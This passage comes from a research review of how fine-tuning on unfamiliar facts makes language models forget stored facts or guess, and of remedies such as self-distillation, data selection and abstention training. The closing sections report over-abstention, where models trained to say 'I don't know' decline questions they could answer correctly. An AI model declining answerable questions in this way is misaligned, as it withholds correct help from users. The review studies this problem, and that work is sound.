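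The same experiment tests the capacity explanation, which holds that a model has limited room for facts and must displace old ones to store new ones. If so, damage should depend on how many facts a model learns, not on what their subjects are called. Learning facts about a million identifiers did almost no harm, which is strong evidence against this explanation here. It is weaker evidence about a model that is already full, because the new facts needed little room. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such answers amount to about one bit for every 200 of the model's parameters.

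The comparison between names used one kind of fact and one small model, which limits how far the result extends. All the subjects were also new, whereas most new facts concern subjects already in a model's training data. Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts for this reason. A model may have learned who Barack Obama is without learning where he was born, and training it on his birthplace could have a different effect from training it on a fact about Bergadena.

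### How one fact can damage another

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of memory. It represents each subject x by a vector k_x, called its key, and each possible answer y by a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W that adds up all the stored pairs:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

where f(x) is the stored answer for x. To answer a question about x, the network gives each answer the score

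s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and outputs the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, the score for Milan would depend only on Milan's own entry. A real network stores many more facts than it has dimensions, so keys overlap and each question also picks up a little of its neighbours' answers.

Fine-tuning on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds another entry to the same matrix. One training step changes Milan's score for an answer y by

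η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The first bracket makes the change positive for Greece and small or negative for most other countries. The second determines how much of that change applies to Milan. Training on a fact about Loc_fcfb46ee pushes just as strongly towards Greece, but if the key for Loc_fcfb46ee hardly overlaps with Milan's, the answer for Milan barely changes.

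Over many lessons, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel, like the steps of someone walking at random. What remains grows with the square root of the number of lessons, which gives an approximate rule:

P(forgetting x) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = M × (average squared overlap)

M is the number of new facts, d the number of dimensions, and m the margin by which the right answer was ahead before fine-tuning. The function g decreases as the quantity in brackets grows, so facts with a wide margin are safer. This is consistent with the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell by about 13 points on HighlyKnown facts and about 21 on MaybeKnown ones, whose margins should be narrower.

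The derivation assumes that the keys are fixed and that each new fact has a different answer. In the experiment, the drift measurements show that the keys move, and countries repeat as answers thousands of times. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the rule only to predict which conditions should do more damage, not how much.

The equation gets even some of those rankings wrong if we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps. For a million identifiers, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S could be at most 10,000, because a squared cosine cannot exceed 1. The identifiers should therefore do far more damage, but they lowered scores by at most 4 points, while the name-like places lowered them by about 10. The equation could still be right if much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and plays no part in storing facts. The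 overlap that matters would then have to be less than a tenth as large for identifiers as for invented names. Nobody has measured that overlap directly, so the equation is a plausible but untested explanation of the results.

### Learning the task but not the facts

If storing new facts causes the damage, preventing the model from storing them should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues did this by freezing some of the weights, which means leaving them unchanged during fine-tuning. A network of this type alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of the factual knowledge. The researchers trained different parts on the same mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts:

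| Weights trained | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Output matrix of the feed-forward layers | 9% | 92% |
| Input matrices of the feed-forward layers | 24% | 88% |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 94% | 78% |
| All weights | 95% | 78% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model still learned to answer in the right format and scored 95% on the known training questions. It was trained on the same unknown examples as the other models, with the same pressure to name an answer, but stored almost none of them and lost almost nothing. Damage is therefore more closely associated with storing new facts than with exposure to them, which is evidence against a habit learned from exposure alone.

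Freezing the feed-forward layers prevents forgetting less reliably in larger models. In two models of seven and eight billion parameters, training only the attention block still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train just one of its weight matrices to prevent it. Attention layers apparently can store new facts when they are big enough.

### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Freezing is no help to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model serves as a teacher. Unlike the teachers described earlier under the same name, this one sees no extra information. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then trained the original on the full mixture, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's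 probabilities:

loss = loss on the training answer + λ × divergence from the copy

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as they differ. The weight λ was 1.

Suppose the frozen copy, asked about Bergadena, gives Italy a probability of 30% and Greece 2%, and the training answer is Greece. If the two terms have equal weight and apply to the models' ordinary probabilities, the best compromise is the average of the two targets. Greece gets 51%, Italy gets 15%, and every other country gets half the probability the copy gave it. The model now answers "Greece" but keeps the copy's ranking of the alternatives. The researchers sharpened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which changes these figures, but Greece still has the highest probability.

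With this penalty, the model learned 93% of the unknown facts, about one point less than with standard fine-tuning. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of about 15. The method also worked in the two larger models, where held-out accuracy ended near 95%, compared with 85–86% after standard fine-tuning.

Limiting changes to the weights worked much less well. The best of the four methods the researchers tried kept 83% of held-out facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. This may be because interference, according to their equation, changes the scores of competing answers. The penalty limits those changes directly, whereas a limit on the weights applies equally to changes that endanger stored facts and changes that don't. The penalty worked about as well when they applied it to only the 76 tokens that the frozen copy rated most probable at each position, but it had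 no benefit when they applied it to 76 random tokens.

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of bare facts, so the small Qwen model was also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. After standard fine-tuning, its accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the best reached in any run. The gap was 1.7 points after self-distillation and 0.9 after attention-only training. A judging model preferred the standard model's responses to reference responses 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training.

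The Alpaca result is encouraging but rests on only 229 factual questions. The 7.4-point fall amounts to 17 questions, and part of it reverses an improvement from earlier in training. Standard fine-tuning ended 2.6 points, or six questions, below the base model. The preference scores come from 200 instructions and varied by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation's small advantage there may be due to chance.

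### Confident errors about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied questions whose answers a model had never learned. They trained small networks from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. This let them track what the networks knew throughout pre-training, without using curated answers.

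The networks first learned how common each attribute was overall. At this stage, they could not predict where a particular person had studied, but they gave each university a probability that matched its overall frequency. After a long plateau, they began to learn facts about individuals. At the same point, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data, and their predictions for those people became worse than the overall frequencies would have been. They were still less confident about those people than about people in the training data, so their confidence still gave some indication of which group a person belonged to.

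The memory equation might also explain why knowledge and overconfidence appear together, although Kaplan and colleagues use it only to explain forgetting. A new name has no stored entry, but its key overlaps with the keys of similar names, so the score for each answer is a sum of contributions from those names' entries. For example, the network could assign someone called James Frida Zhu a university it had learned for other people called James or Zhu. On this view, the network gives false answers about unfamiliar people because it reads other people's entries, and it forgets facts when training overwrites those entries. It would not need training on unknown questions to give false answers about unfamiliar people.

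Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a network on biographies of new people. Its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and the collapse was worse with more new people. Mixing the old biographies back in, a method called replay, helped the network recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training caused no such collapse and improved its knowledge of them.

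The network's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a much simpler network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour when it learned new pairs of random vectors. The researchers concluded that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward memories. That agrees with the interference explanation, and a network that only matches vectors can hardly have learned a conversational habit.

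In the small networks, however, old knowledge collapsed before they had learned the new facts, whereas in the larger PaLM 2-S and Qwen models it declined as they learned them. This may be because the small networks had stored nothing except these biographies, so training on new people disturbed everything. Early stopping would have protected PaLM 2-S from most of the damage, but it would not have helped the small networks.

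### When a whole kind of fact is unknown

Name similarity does not explain everything either. Dang and colleagues found that unknown facts about invented people did the most damage when every training example of one kind was unknown. They compared two versions of each training set. In both, they replaced a share of the examples for one attribute, such as university, with questions about people unknown to the model. They kept the remaining known examples for that attribute in one version and deleted them in the other.

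Both versions contained the same number of unknown people, with names drawn from the same lists, so their names should have overlapped equally with those in the test. Yet the version without known examples did much more damage. Gekhman and colleagues got a similar result. With early stopping, their model answered 53% of MaybeKnown questions correctly after training on Unknown examples alone, and 68% after training on the natural mixture.

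A habit of ignoring the name, like the one in Ghosal and colleagues' small network, would explain this result well. Interference can also explain part of it, since known examples may repair the damage as unknown examples cause it.

The pattern of damage also fits a habit that depends on wording. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested it on variants of those questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

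The most telling result comes from the remedy of adding known material late in training. When this material made up a fifth of the total and the rest concerned only unknown people, the model answered the test questions almost as accurately as one trained only on known people. Mixing the same material in from the beginning worked less well. The test questions were about other people, whom the model had learned about only before fine-tuning. Training on one person's university cannot restore a lost fact about another's, so the model must have kept most of those facts but stopped retrieving them.

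That evidence applies to short training. Dang and colleagues used three epochs by default, which is too few for a model to store most of the new facts. After 50 epochs, PaLM 2-S may have lost facts as well as access to them. Attention fell in Dang and colleagues' experiment but stayed stable in Zucchet and colleagues'. Dang's group fine-tuned a general-purpose model on questions, while Zucchet's fine-tuned a small network on more biographies, so both results may be right for their own setups.

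### Forgetting and guessing are different errors

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference, rather than habit, explains their results. They make a good case for this explanation of forgetting. The amount of forgetting varies with how closely the new names resemble the old ones, is small when the model cannot store the new facts, and shrinks when training includes a penalty for changing the model's earlier outputs. We would not expect any of these patterns if the cause were a habit of answering whatever the question is about.

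But Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned that a model would invent an answer when it had never known one. Kaplan and colleagues count errors only on questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether the model invented answers more often afterward. A model could learn a million identifiers and remember where every real city is, but still name a county for every hamlet it has never heard of.

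The question-answering comparisons above could not have detected a change in that behaviour, because their training sets gave a factual answer to every question. PaLM 2-S got 0.7% of the Unknown test questions right after 50 epochs on HighlyKnown examples, and 3.2% after 50 epochs on Unknown examples. In both cases nearly all its answers to these questions were false, and it never had the option of declining. This agrees with the earlier point that removing unknown examples does not teach caution.

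The remedies have the same limit. In self-distillation, the penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy that was trained only on known facts and learned from them to answer every question. The penalty should therefore preserve the copy's tendency to guess about Benedict as well as what the model knows about Milan.

### A separate habit for strange names

The identifier experiment may also be weaker evidence about forgetting than it seems, because a model could learn a habit that applies only to names that look a certain way. This possibility is an inference from the studies' results, and none of the studies tests it.

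An identifier like Loc_fcfb46ee is easy to tell apart from an ordinary name. Kaplan and colleagues trained a probe on the base model's internal states to distinguish cities from other things. In the last layers, the average probability it gave of being a city was 0.91 for real cities, 0.71 for invented names and 0.29 for identifiers. The base model therefore already has the information it would need to treat identifiers separately. During fine-tuning, it could learn to guess, or to use newly stored answers, when it sees an identifier, while still recalling facts about ordinary names. Kang and colleagues showed that models can learn one response for familiar questions and another for unfamiliar ones.

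A learned habit of guessing would also cause more damage when the invented names look more like real cities, because it would be harder for the model to guess about the invented names without also guessing about the real ones. The two explanations differ in what spreads from one name to another, which is a particular wrong answer if memory is damaged and a tendency to guess if the model has learned a habit.

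To test for this difference, researchers could again assign countries to invented places at random, then examine the model's wrong answers about real cities. If the new facts alter the model's memory of old ones, a wrong country for Milan should match the countries assigned to the invented names closest to Milan more often than expected by chance. If the model has learned to guess, its errors should follow the overall mix of countries in the training data, regardless of nearby names.

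Testing the original argument would require a model that answers familiar questions and says "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. Researchers could train three copies of it further, one on only facts it already knows, one on the countries of random identifiers, and one on the countries of places with plausible names. They would then ask all three copies about famous cities, real hamlets the model has never known, and identifiers that were not in the training data.

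If interference is the only cause, the copy trained on identifiers should still answer correctly about the cities and decline to answer about the hamlets. If training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of guessing, that copy should still answer correctly about the cities but start naming countries for the hamlets. If the habit depends on what the name looks like, the copy should guess about new identifiers but decline to answer about the hamlets. Training on identifiers tests the habit more cleanly because it hardly disturbs stored facts, whereas the copy trained on name-like places would probably lose some facts about cities in any case.

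## Choosing training answers the model already knows

Training a model on answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess, damage its stored facts, or both. A developer can avoid either harm by leaving such answers out, as Gekhman and colleagues did with the Unknown examples. But training data is rarely sorted by what a particular model knows, and its demonstrator often knows far more than the model does.

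### Copying a stronger model

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies. Goldberg warned, as described earlier, that such models would both invent facts and decline questions they could answer. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the practice in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their main training set held up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

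Paid online raters judged about 70% of the best copy's replies at least as good as ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, however, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score fell from 17 to 10 after this training, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The scoring required an exact match, so chattier answers, rather than lost knowledge, may explain part of the fall.

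The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's replies and 99% of the copy's after 20 million tokens of training. In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but got everything wrong. These results are more direct evidence than the experiments on unfamiliar answers that a tone of certainty carries over to new questions. But the researchers did not separate questions whose answers the model knew from those it didn't, so the tone may have changed equally for both.

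A narrower training set raised accuracy instead. After training on 6,000 short questions and answers ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, the two LLaMA models scored 22 and 27. Copying a better-informed demonstrator can therefore help a model produce facts in the form a test requires. It doesn't follow that the model guesses less, because these scores count right answers and don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

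Goldberg's prediction about abstention remains largely untested here, because Gudibande and colleagues did not measure whether the copies declined questions when they didn't know the answer. The copies did pick up ChatGPT's reluctance to produce toxic text, so refusals can transfer.

Later results also show a model's manner improving without its accuracy. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two versions of the Alpaca instructions, one with answers from an older OpenAI model and one with answers from GPT-4. On MT-Bench, which tests instruction following, the model scored 64.3 with GPT-4's answers and 51.9 with the older model's. About 42% of the statements in its biographies were true in both cases, but GPT-4's answers increased the number of statements from 17 to 32, so the number of false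 ones nearly doubled.

### Using the model's own answers

ChatGPT differs from a small model in style and skill as well as knowledge. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a teacher that differed only in the information it was given. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in its prompt. The documents raised the share of true facts, as measured by FActScore, from 39.1% to 55.4%.

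They then fine-tuned the same base model on each set of biographies and tested the resulting models on biographies of other people, without documents. The model trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate, at 35.7% compared with 37.9%. The gap is small, but it widened under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred reply was always the biography written with documents. It rose to 41.6% when both replies came from the model's memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

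This is close to a direct test of Gao's argument. The documents are the hidden information h, and the model learned to write as if it had read them.

Lin and colleagues built their method, also called FLAME, on this result. They began with 3,200 instructions with human answers, and used a fine-tuned model to separate instructions that needed factual answers, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee", from those that didn't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. They kept the human answers to the non-factual instructions. For each factual one, they showed the base model five similar instructions with human answers as examples, then sampled ten answers from it.

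With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of true facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Each biography had about seven fewer false facts and only one fewer true fact. On a second set of factual prompts, the share rose from 38.6% to 41.4%, and on a third it stayed at about 54%. A judging model preferred the new model's replies to the standard model's 51% of the time. When Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers for every instruction, this fell to 48%, so the human answers were still useful where facts did not matter.

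Part of the gain remained after later training. Preference training for helpfulness made replies longer and lowered the standard model's biography score to 42.3%. The model trained with the full FLAME procedure, which adds preference pairs chosen for accuracy, scored 47.9%. The base model, prompted with five example biographies and not fine-tuned, had scored 53.1%.

### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

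Treat each possible answer as a single choice. One training step on a target answer t changes the score behind the model's probability p(y) for answer y in proportion to

1[y = t] − p(y)

where the first term is 1 if y is the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "Louisiana" a probability of 6% for Benedict, and the targets are samples of its own answers. Then "Louisiana" is the target 6% of the time, which pushes its score up by 0.94, and some other answer is the target 94% of the time, which pushes it down by 0.06. The pushes cancel, and the same holds for every other answer. If the target is always "Hubbard County", the pushes all go the same way until the model has stored it.

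The cancellation holds only on average, so a developer who samples one answer per question and trains on it for many epochs will teach the model that particular guess. FLAME's training does change the model, because its samples come from prompts with five examples. The model learns to respond without examples roughly as it did with them.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own samples but weights them by score, so the model changes only where some of its replies score better than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and found that, at equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of old ones. Models forgot more the further their probabilities had moved from the original model's, measured on prompts from the new task. This fits the success of Kaplan and colleagues' penalty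 for departing from a frozen copy.

On-policy self-distillation, described earlier in the 2026 work on reasoning, combines a model's own samples with a better-informed teacher. The student writes the reply and the teacher corrects it token by token, so the student is trained on text it would write itself. But if only the teacher is given "Hubbard County", the student is still trained to produce a fact it lacks. Using the model's own samples limits unnecessary changes to the model, but it prevents this problem only if the teacher has no information the student lacks.

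### Selecting questions by familiarity

A model's own answers can still be false, so some developers check them before deciding what to train on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's procedure, which starts with a passage of pre-training text. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage, then answers it several times without seeing the passage. It then grades the answers for correctness and informativeness, using the passage as a reference. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training answer.

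Because the questions come from pre-training text, the model has at least been trained on the relevant fact, and the grader can check answers against that text. The procedure also trains the model to refuse some questions, so it does more than filter answers. Meta's description of the procedure does not include a comparison with a model trained without it.

Si and colleagues' method, NOVA, only selects. It samples several answers from the base model for each instruction and calculates

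familiarity = (share of samples that agree with the training answer) / (spread of the samples)

For the top line, a separate language model groups the samples that imply one another and finds the group that the training answer belongs to. For the bottom line, NOVA measures how widely the model's internal states vary at the ends of its answers. If the model places Benedict in a different state each time, the spread is wide and none of its answers agree with "Hubbard County". Consistency alone would not be enough, because a model with a firm misconception has a narrow spread even though its answers don't agree with the training answer.

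NOVA then averages each example's familiarity rank with its rank for quality, as scored by a reward model. Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the top 5% of the Alpaca instructions with GPT-4's answers, about 2,600 examples, and also tried each ranking alone:

| Training data | True facts in biographies | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
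| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Selecting equally few examples by quality alone helped accuracy little, so most of NOVA's gain comes from choosing familiar examples rather than from using fewer. The gain also doesn't come from writing less, since NOVA's biographies contained slightly more facts than those of the model trained on the whole set. The third row shows the drawback. Examples that are familiar to a base model tend to leave out the complex instructions and fluent answers that would teach it to be a good assistant.

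### Trimming long answers

A filter that keeps or discards whole answers works better for short answers than for long ones. Suppose a biography contains ten facts and the model has an 80% chance of knowing each one, independently of the others. The model would know all ten facts in only 11% of such biographies. The developer must either discard the other 89% or accept a training set in which most biographies contain some facts the model doesn't know.

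*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way to make training answers from the correct parts of a model's own responses. The base model, given four examples, writes a response, and software splits it into fragments, such as single factual statements or steps of a solution. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks each fragment against a reference. In a biography, where one statement doesn't depend on another, HALT deletes the false ones. In mathematics, code and medical explanations, it cuts the response at the first error and adds "Unsure from here".

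The researchers trained one Llama 3 70B model on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding together. Of the fragments it produced, 87% were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning, but it gave much less complete answers. Completeness is the share of the fragments needed for a full answer that the model got right. The results section reports the new model's completeness as 25%, and the abstract reports it as 53% of the standard model's level. These figures agree if the standard model's completeness was about 47%, but the introduction gives the new model's completeness as 51%.

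Based on the 25% figure, for every 100 fragments needed, the standard model would supply roughly 47 correct and 45 wrong, and the HALT model 25 correct and 4 wrong. A doctor might accept fewer correct fragments in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but a programmer who needs code that runs might not.

Developers can adjust how cautious the model becomes. HALT samples five responses to each prompt and ranks them by accuracy, and building the training answer from a less accurate response gives a more cautious model. The two least accurate responses were unusable because models trained on them produced almost nothing correct. As a control, the researchers also cut responses at random to the same average length. HALT did better than this control in most comparisons on a measure that combines correctness and completeness, so shorter answers don't fully explain its advantage.

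### Teaching the facts first

Another option is to leave the answers as they are and teach the model the missing facts before training it on the task. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, did this with two small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen base model. They trained the first, the knowledge module, on plain statements of every fact the training answers needed. They then froze it and trained the second, the skill module, to write the answers. After training, they removed the knowledge module and kept the skill module for use.

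During the second stage the model already has each fact, so it doesn't need to guess or store anything new. To strengthen this effect, Liu and colleagues invented people and made several knowledge modules with different facts about each person. One module might hold only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace, and the training biography always matched the module in use. The skill module could do well with every knowledge module only by retrieving the facts stored there.

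The model learned to answer from whichever knowledge module was attached. The researchers made two new modules, one in which the invented Mira Telka was an astrophysicist and one in which she was an architect. On questions of this kind, the model's answer matched the attached module about 95% of the time. The model had not stored the invented facts it was trained with. With no module attached, it answered only 4% of the questions about those facts, compared with 58% for a model fine-tuned on them directly.

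The method, called Prereq-Tune, also outperformed simpler remedies on Llama 3 8B. The first two columns give the share of true claims and the last gives the share of right answers:

| Training | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| The model's own answers, as in FLAME | 30.3% | 67.9% | not tested |
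| Prereq-Tune's data without its first stage | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in this group of studies that the knowledge mismatch does harm. Both models were trained on the same task data, but only one already had the facts it contained. Having the facts first raised accuracy on biographies from 15% to 45%. Prereq-Tune's biographies made about a fifth fewer claims, but it still did better when Liu and colleagues compared methods at similar lengths. The experiment can't show whether the harm comes from a habit of guessing or from damaged memory, because the knowledge module removes the cause of both.

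The simpler remedies look less dependable. Training only on familiar subjects improved results on biographies but slightly worsened them on the other two tasks. Training on the model's own answers did worse than standard fine-tuning on both long tasks, contrary to Lin and colleagues' results with a much larger model and mixed instructions. An eight-billion-parameter model gets most of an obscure person's biography wrong from memory, and training it to copy those errors does nothing to correct them.

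### The limits of fitting data to the model

Selecting questions by familiarity and trimming long answers both depend on a test of what the model knows, and such tests are unstable. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compared several of them on six models with multiple-choice questions. Minor changes such as reordering the options altered which questions were marked as unknown, and different tests often gave conflicting results for the same model. Filtering with such a test will therefore keep some answers the model doesn't know and discard some it does. Because models differ in what they know, a developer also has to repeat the test for each new base model.

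Checking long answers piece by piece introduces errors. On average, HALT's checker misjudged 0.27 of the 9.6 statements in a biography, but was off by 1.1 lines in a 7.9-line program. A fragment that passes may also be a lucky guess. Lin and colleagues tried to refine their accuracy scores by checking only sentences that made factual claims, but the share of true facts in biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%. They attributed the drop to errors in identifying those sentences.

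Training on answers the model already knows can also reduce its skill. HALT compared training on a dataset's reference solutions with training on the best of five attempts by the model itself. Training Llama 3 70B on its own attempts instead of the reference solutions lowered correctness from 81% to 76% in mathematics and from 38% to 35% in coding. Reference solutions can teach methods that carry over to new problems, and a filter built to exclude unfamiliar facts may exclude those methods too.

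The largest gap in this approach is that training only on familiar questions does not teach a model to abstain when it can't answer. NOVA's models responded to every request for a biography, and about half of what they wrote was still false. Llama 3's refusals and HALT's "Unsure from here" address this gap by showing the model what to do when it doesn't know.

Liu and colleagues extended Prereq-Tune to train a model to decline questions it can't answer. They left some invented facts out of the knowledge module and made "I don't know" the training answer to questions about them. The resulting model declined 86% of the real questions it could not answer, about the same as a model trained with "I don't know" labels on real data. It also declined 34% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 36% for the other model.

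## Training models to say they do not know

Abstention fine-tuning keeps the questions a model can't answer, which filtering would remove, and changes their answers. For example, "Where is Benedict located?" stays in the training set, but its answer becomes "I don't know". In Gao's terms, the developer replaces a demonstrator who had looked everything up with one who knows only what the model knows.

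### Making the labels

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set, once or several times.
2. Compare its replies with the reference answers.
3. Keep the reference answer where the model was right often enough, and write "I don't know" where it wasn't.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The loss is the same as in ordinary SFT, so this is still behaviour cloning. But a training step on the Benedict question now makes "I don't know" more likely and the guesses less likely.

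In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each question once and counted the question as known if the reply matched the reference answer. In their main version, they kept the reference answer in the training examples even for unknown questions. They then added a question asking whether the model was sure, and trained it to continue with "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for the rest. A user therefore sees the answer before learning whether the model is sure of it.

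This design still trains the model to copy "Hubbard County" without having known it. That could damage stored facts, although a single pass through the data is probably too short to store many new facts. Every answer in the training data is true, so the model can't learn the verdict from whether the answer is true. It has to learn it from how familiar the question is, or from whether it would have given the reference answer itself.

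Two other early papers labelled the questions differently. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled several answers to each question and adjusted the training target to the share that were correct, according to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024). *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also sampled repeatedly, and taught the model to decline the questions it got wrong. Cheng's group also tried direct preference optimisation, training the model to prefer an admission of uncertainty to a wrong answer, according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026).

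The number of attempts matters most for questions that a model sometimes gets right. With one attempt, the label for a question it answers correctly half the time is effectively random. Repeated attempts give a steadier estimate of how often the model is right, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off for counting the answer as known.

### What R-Tuning achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each model by average precision, which is highest when the model is more confident in all its right answers than in any of its wrong ones. R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons on two sets of questions, but most of the gains for the two smaller models were under one point. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 10 to 17 points in three of its four comparisons.

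A variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without using the reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers calculate the entropy

u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ) ln p(aⱼ)

where p(aⱼ) is the share of the ten replies that gave answer aⱼ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". If the ten replies on Benedict are four for Louisiana, three for New Mexico, two for Texas and one for Washington, u is 1.28. If all ten agree, u is zero, even if all ten are wrong, so this variant trains a model to be sure of its firm misconceptions. It still scored higher than the original in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

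Zhang and colleagues also tested models on questions that nobody should answer, because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. Models trained with R-Tuning declined 87–99% of these questions, although the question sets were not part of their training. The researchers call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But the sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

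The same test gives mixed evidence on whether training models to copy answers makes them decline less often. The researchers told both the base models and the ordinarily fine-tuned ones that they could decline. On all three question sets, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate of the smallest and largest models, in one case from 24% to 6%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

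### The exchange in a thousand questions

Gekhman and colleagues ran the clearest closed-book test of relabelling. They took a training set of half Known and half Unknown questions, replaced the answers to the Unknown half with "I don't know", and fine-tuned PaLM 2-S with early stopping. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The first two rows below give these results per thousand questions. The third row shows the expected result if the model trained on the original answers declined the same number of questions at random.

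| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original answers | 430 | 570 | 0 |
| Trained on the relabelled answers | 363 | 224 | 413 |
| Declining at random | 252 | 335 | 413 |

Relabelling removed 346 wrong answers and 67 right ones. This benefits a user if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The model kept 111 more right answers than random refusal at the same rate, so it had learned something about which questions to decline.

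Relabelling also protected the model during long training. After 50 epochs, the ordinary model had lost about four points of accuracy. The relabelled model by then answered 55.6% of the questions and was still right on 61.8% of those. Both explanations of the damage predict this, because "I don't know" gives the model no guess to copy and no new fact to store.

But more than a third of the relabelled model's answers were still false, probably mostly because of the labels. SliCK counts a question as Known even if the model hardly ever gets it right, so the 17% of questions in the WeaklyKnown category kept their reference answers. A model that answered every Known question and declined every Unknown one, with the accuracy PaLM 2-S reached in each category after ordinary fine-tuning, would give about 415 right answers and 225 wrong ones. The real model made almost the same number of errors.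 If the WeaklyKnown questions had also been labelled "I don't know", a model that followed the labels perfectly would give only about 80 wrong answers, and about 24 fewer right ones.

This is a rough calculation for one model, but it suggests that the cut-off deserves as much attention as the training method. Gekhman and colleagues chose their cut-off to identify facts that were new to the model, not to decide when it should answer.

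### Why models decline what they know

Over-abstention eliminated a larger share of correct answers in the work by Cheng's group. Zhu and colleagues report that relabelling lowered the share of questions their model answered correctly from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. This is a loss of more than a third of the correct answers, compared with about a sixth for PaLM 2-S.

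A model trained to say "I don't know" may also decline questions it can answer, partly because it copies refusals as readily as answers. The label reflects what the model knew, but the loss rewards any cue that predicts the label. If most questions about hamlets are labelled "I don't know" and most questions about capitals aren't, the model can do well by declining any question that seems to be about a hamlet, including those it can answer. It also copies the overall rate of refusals, as Kang and colleagues showed by assigning the labels at random. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one in all their refusal training, which would push any model towards declining.

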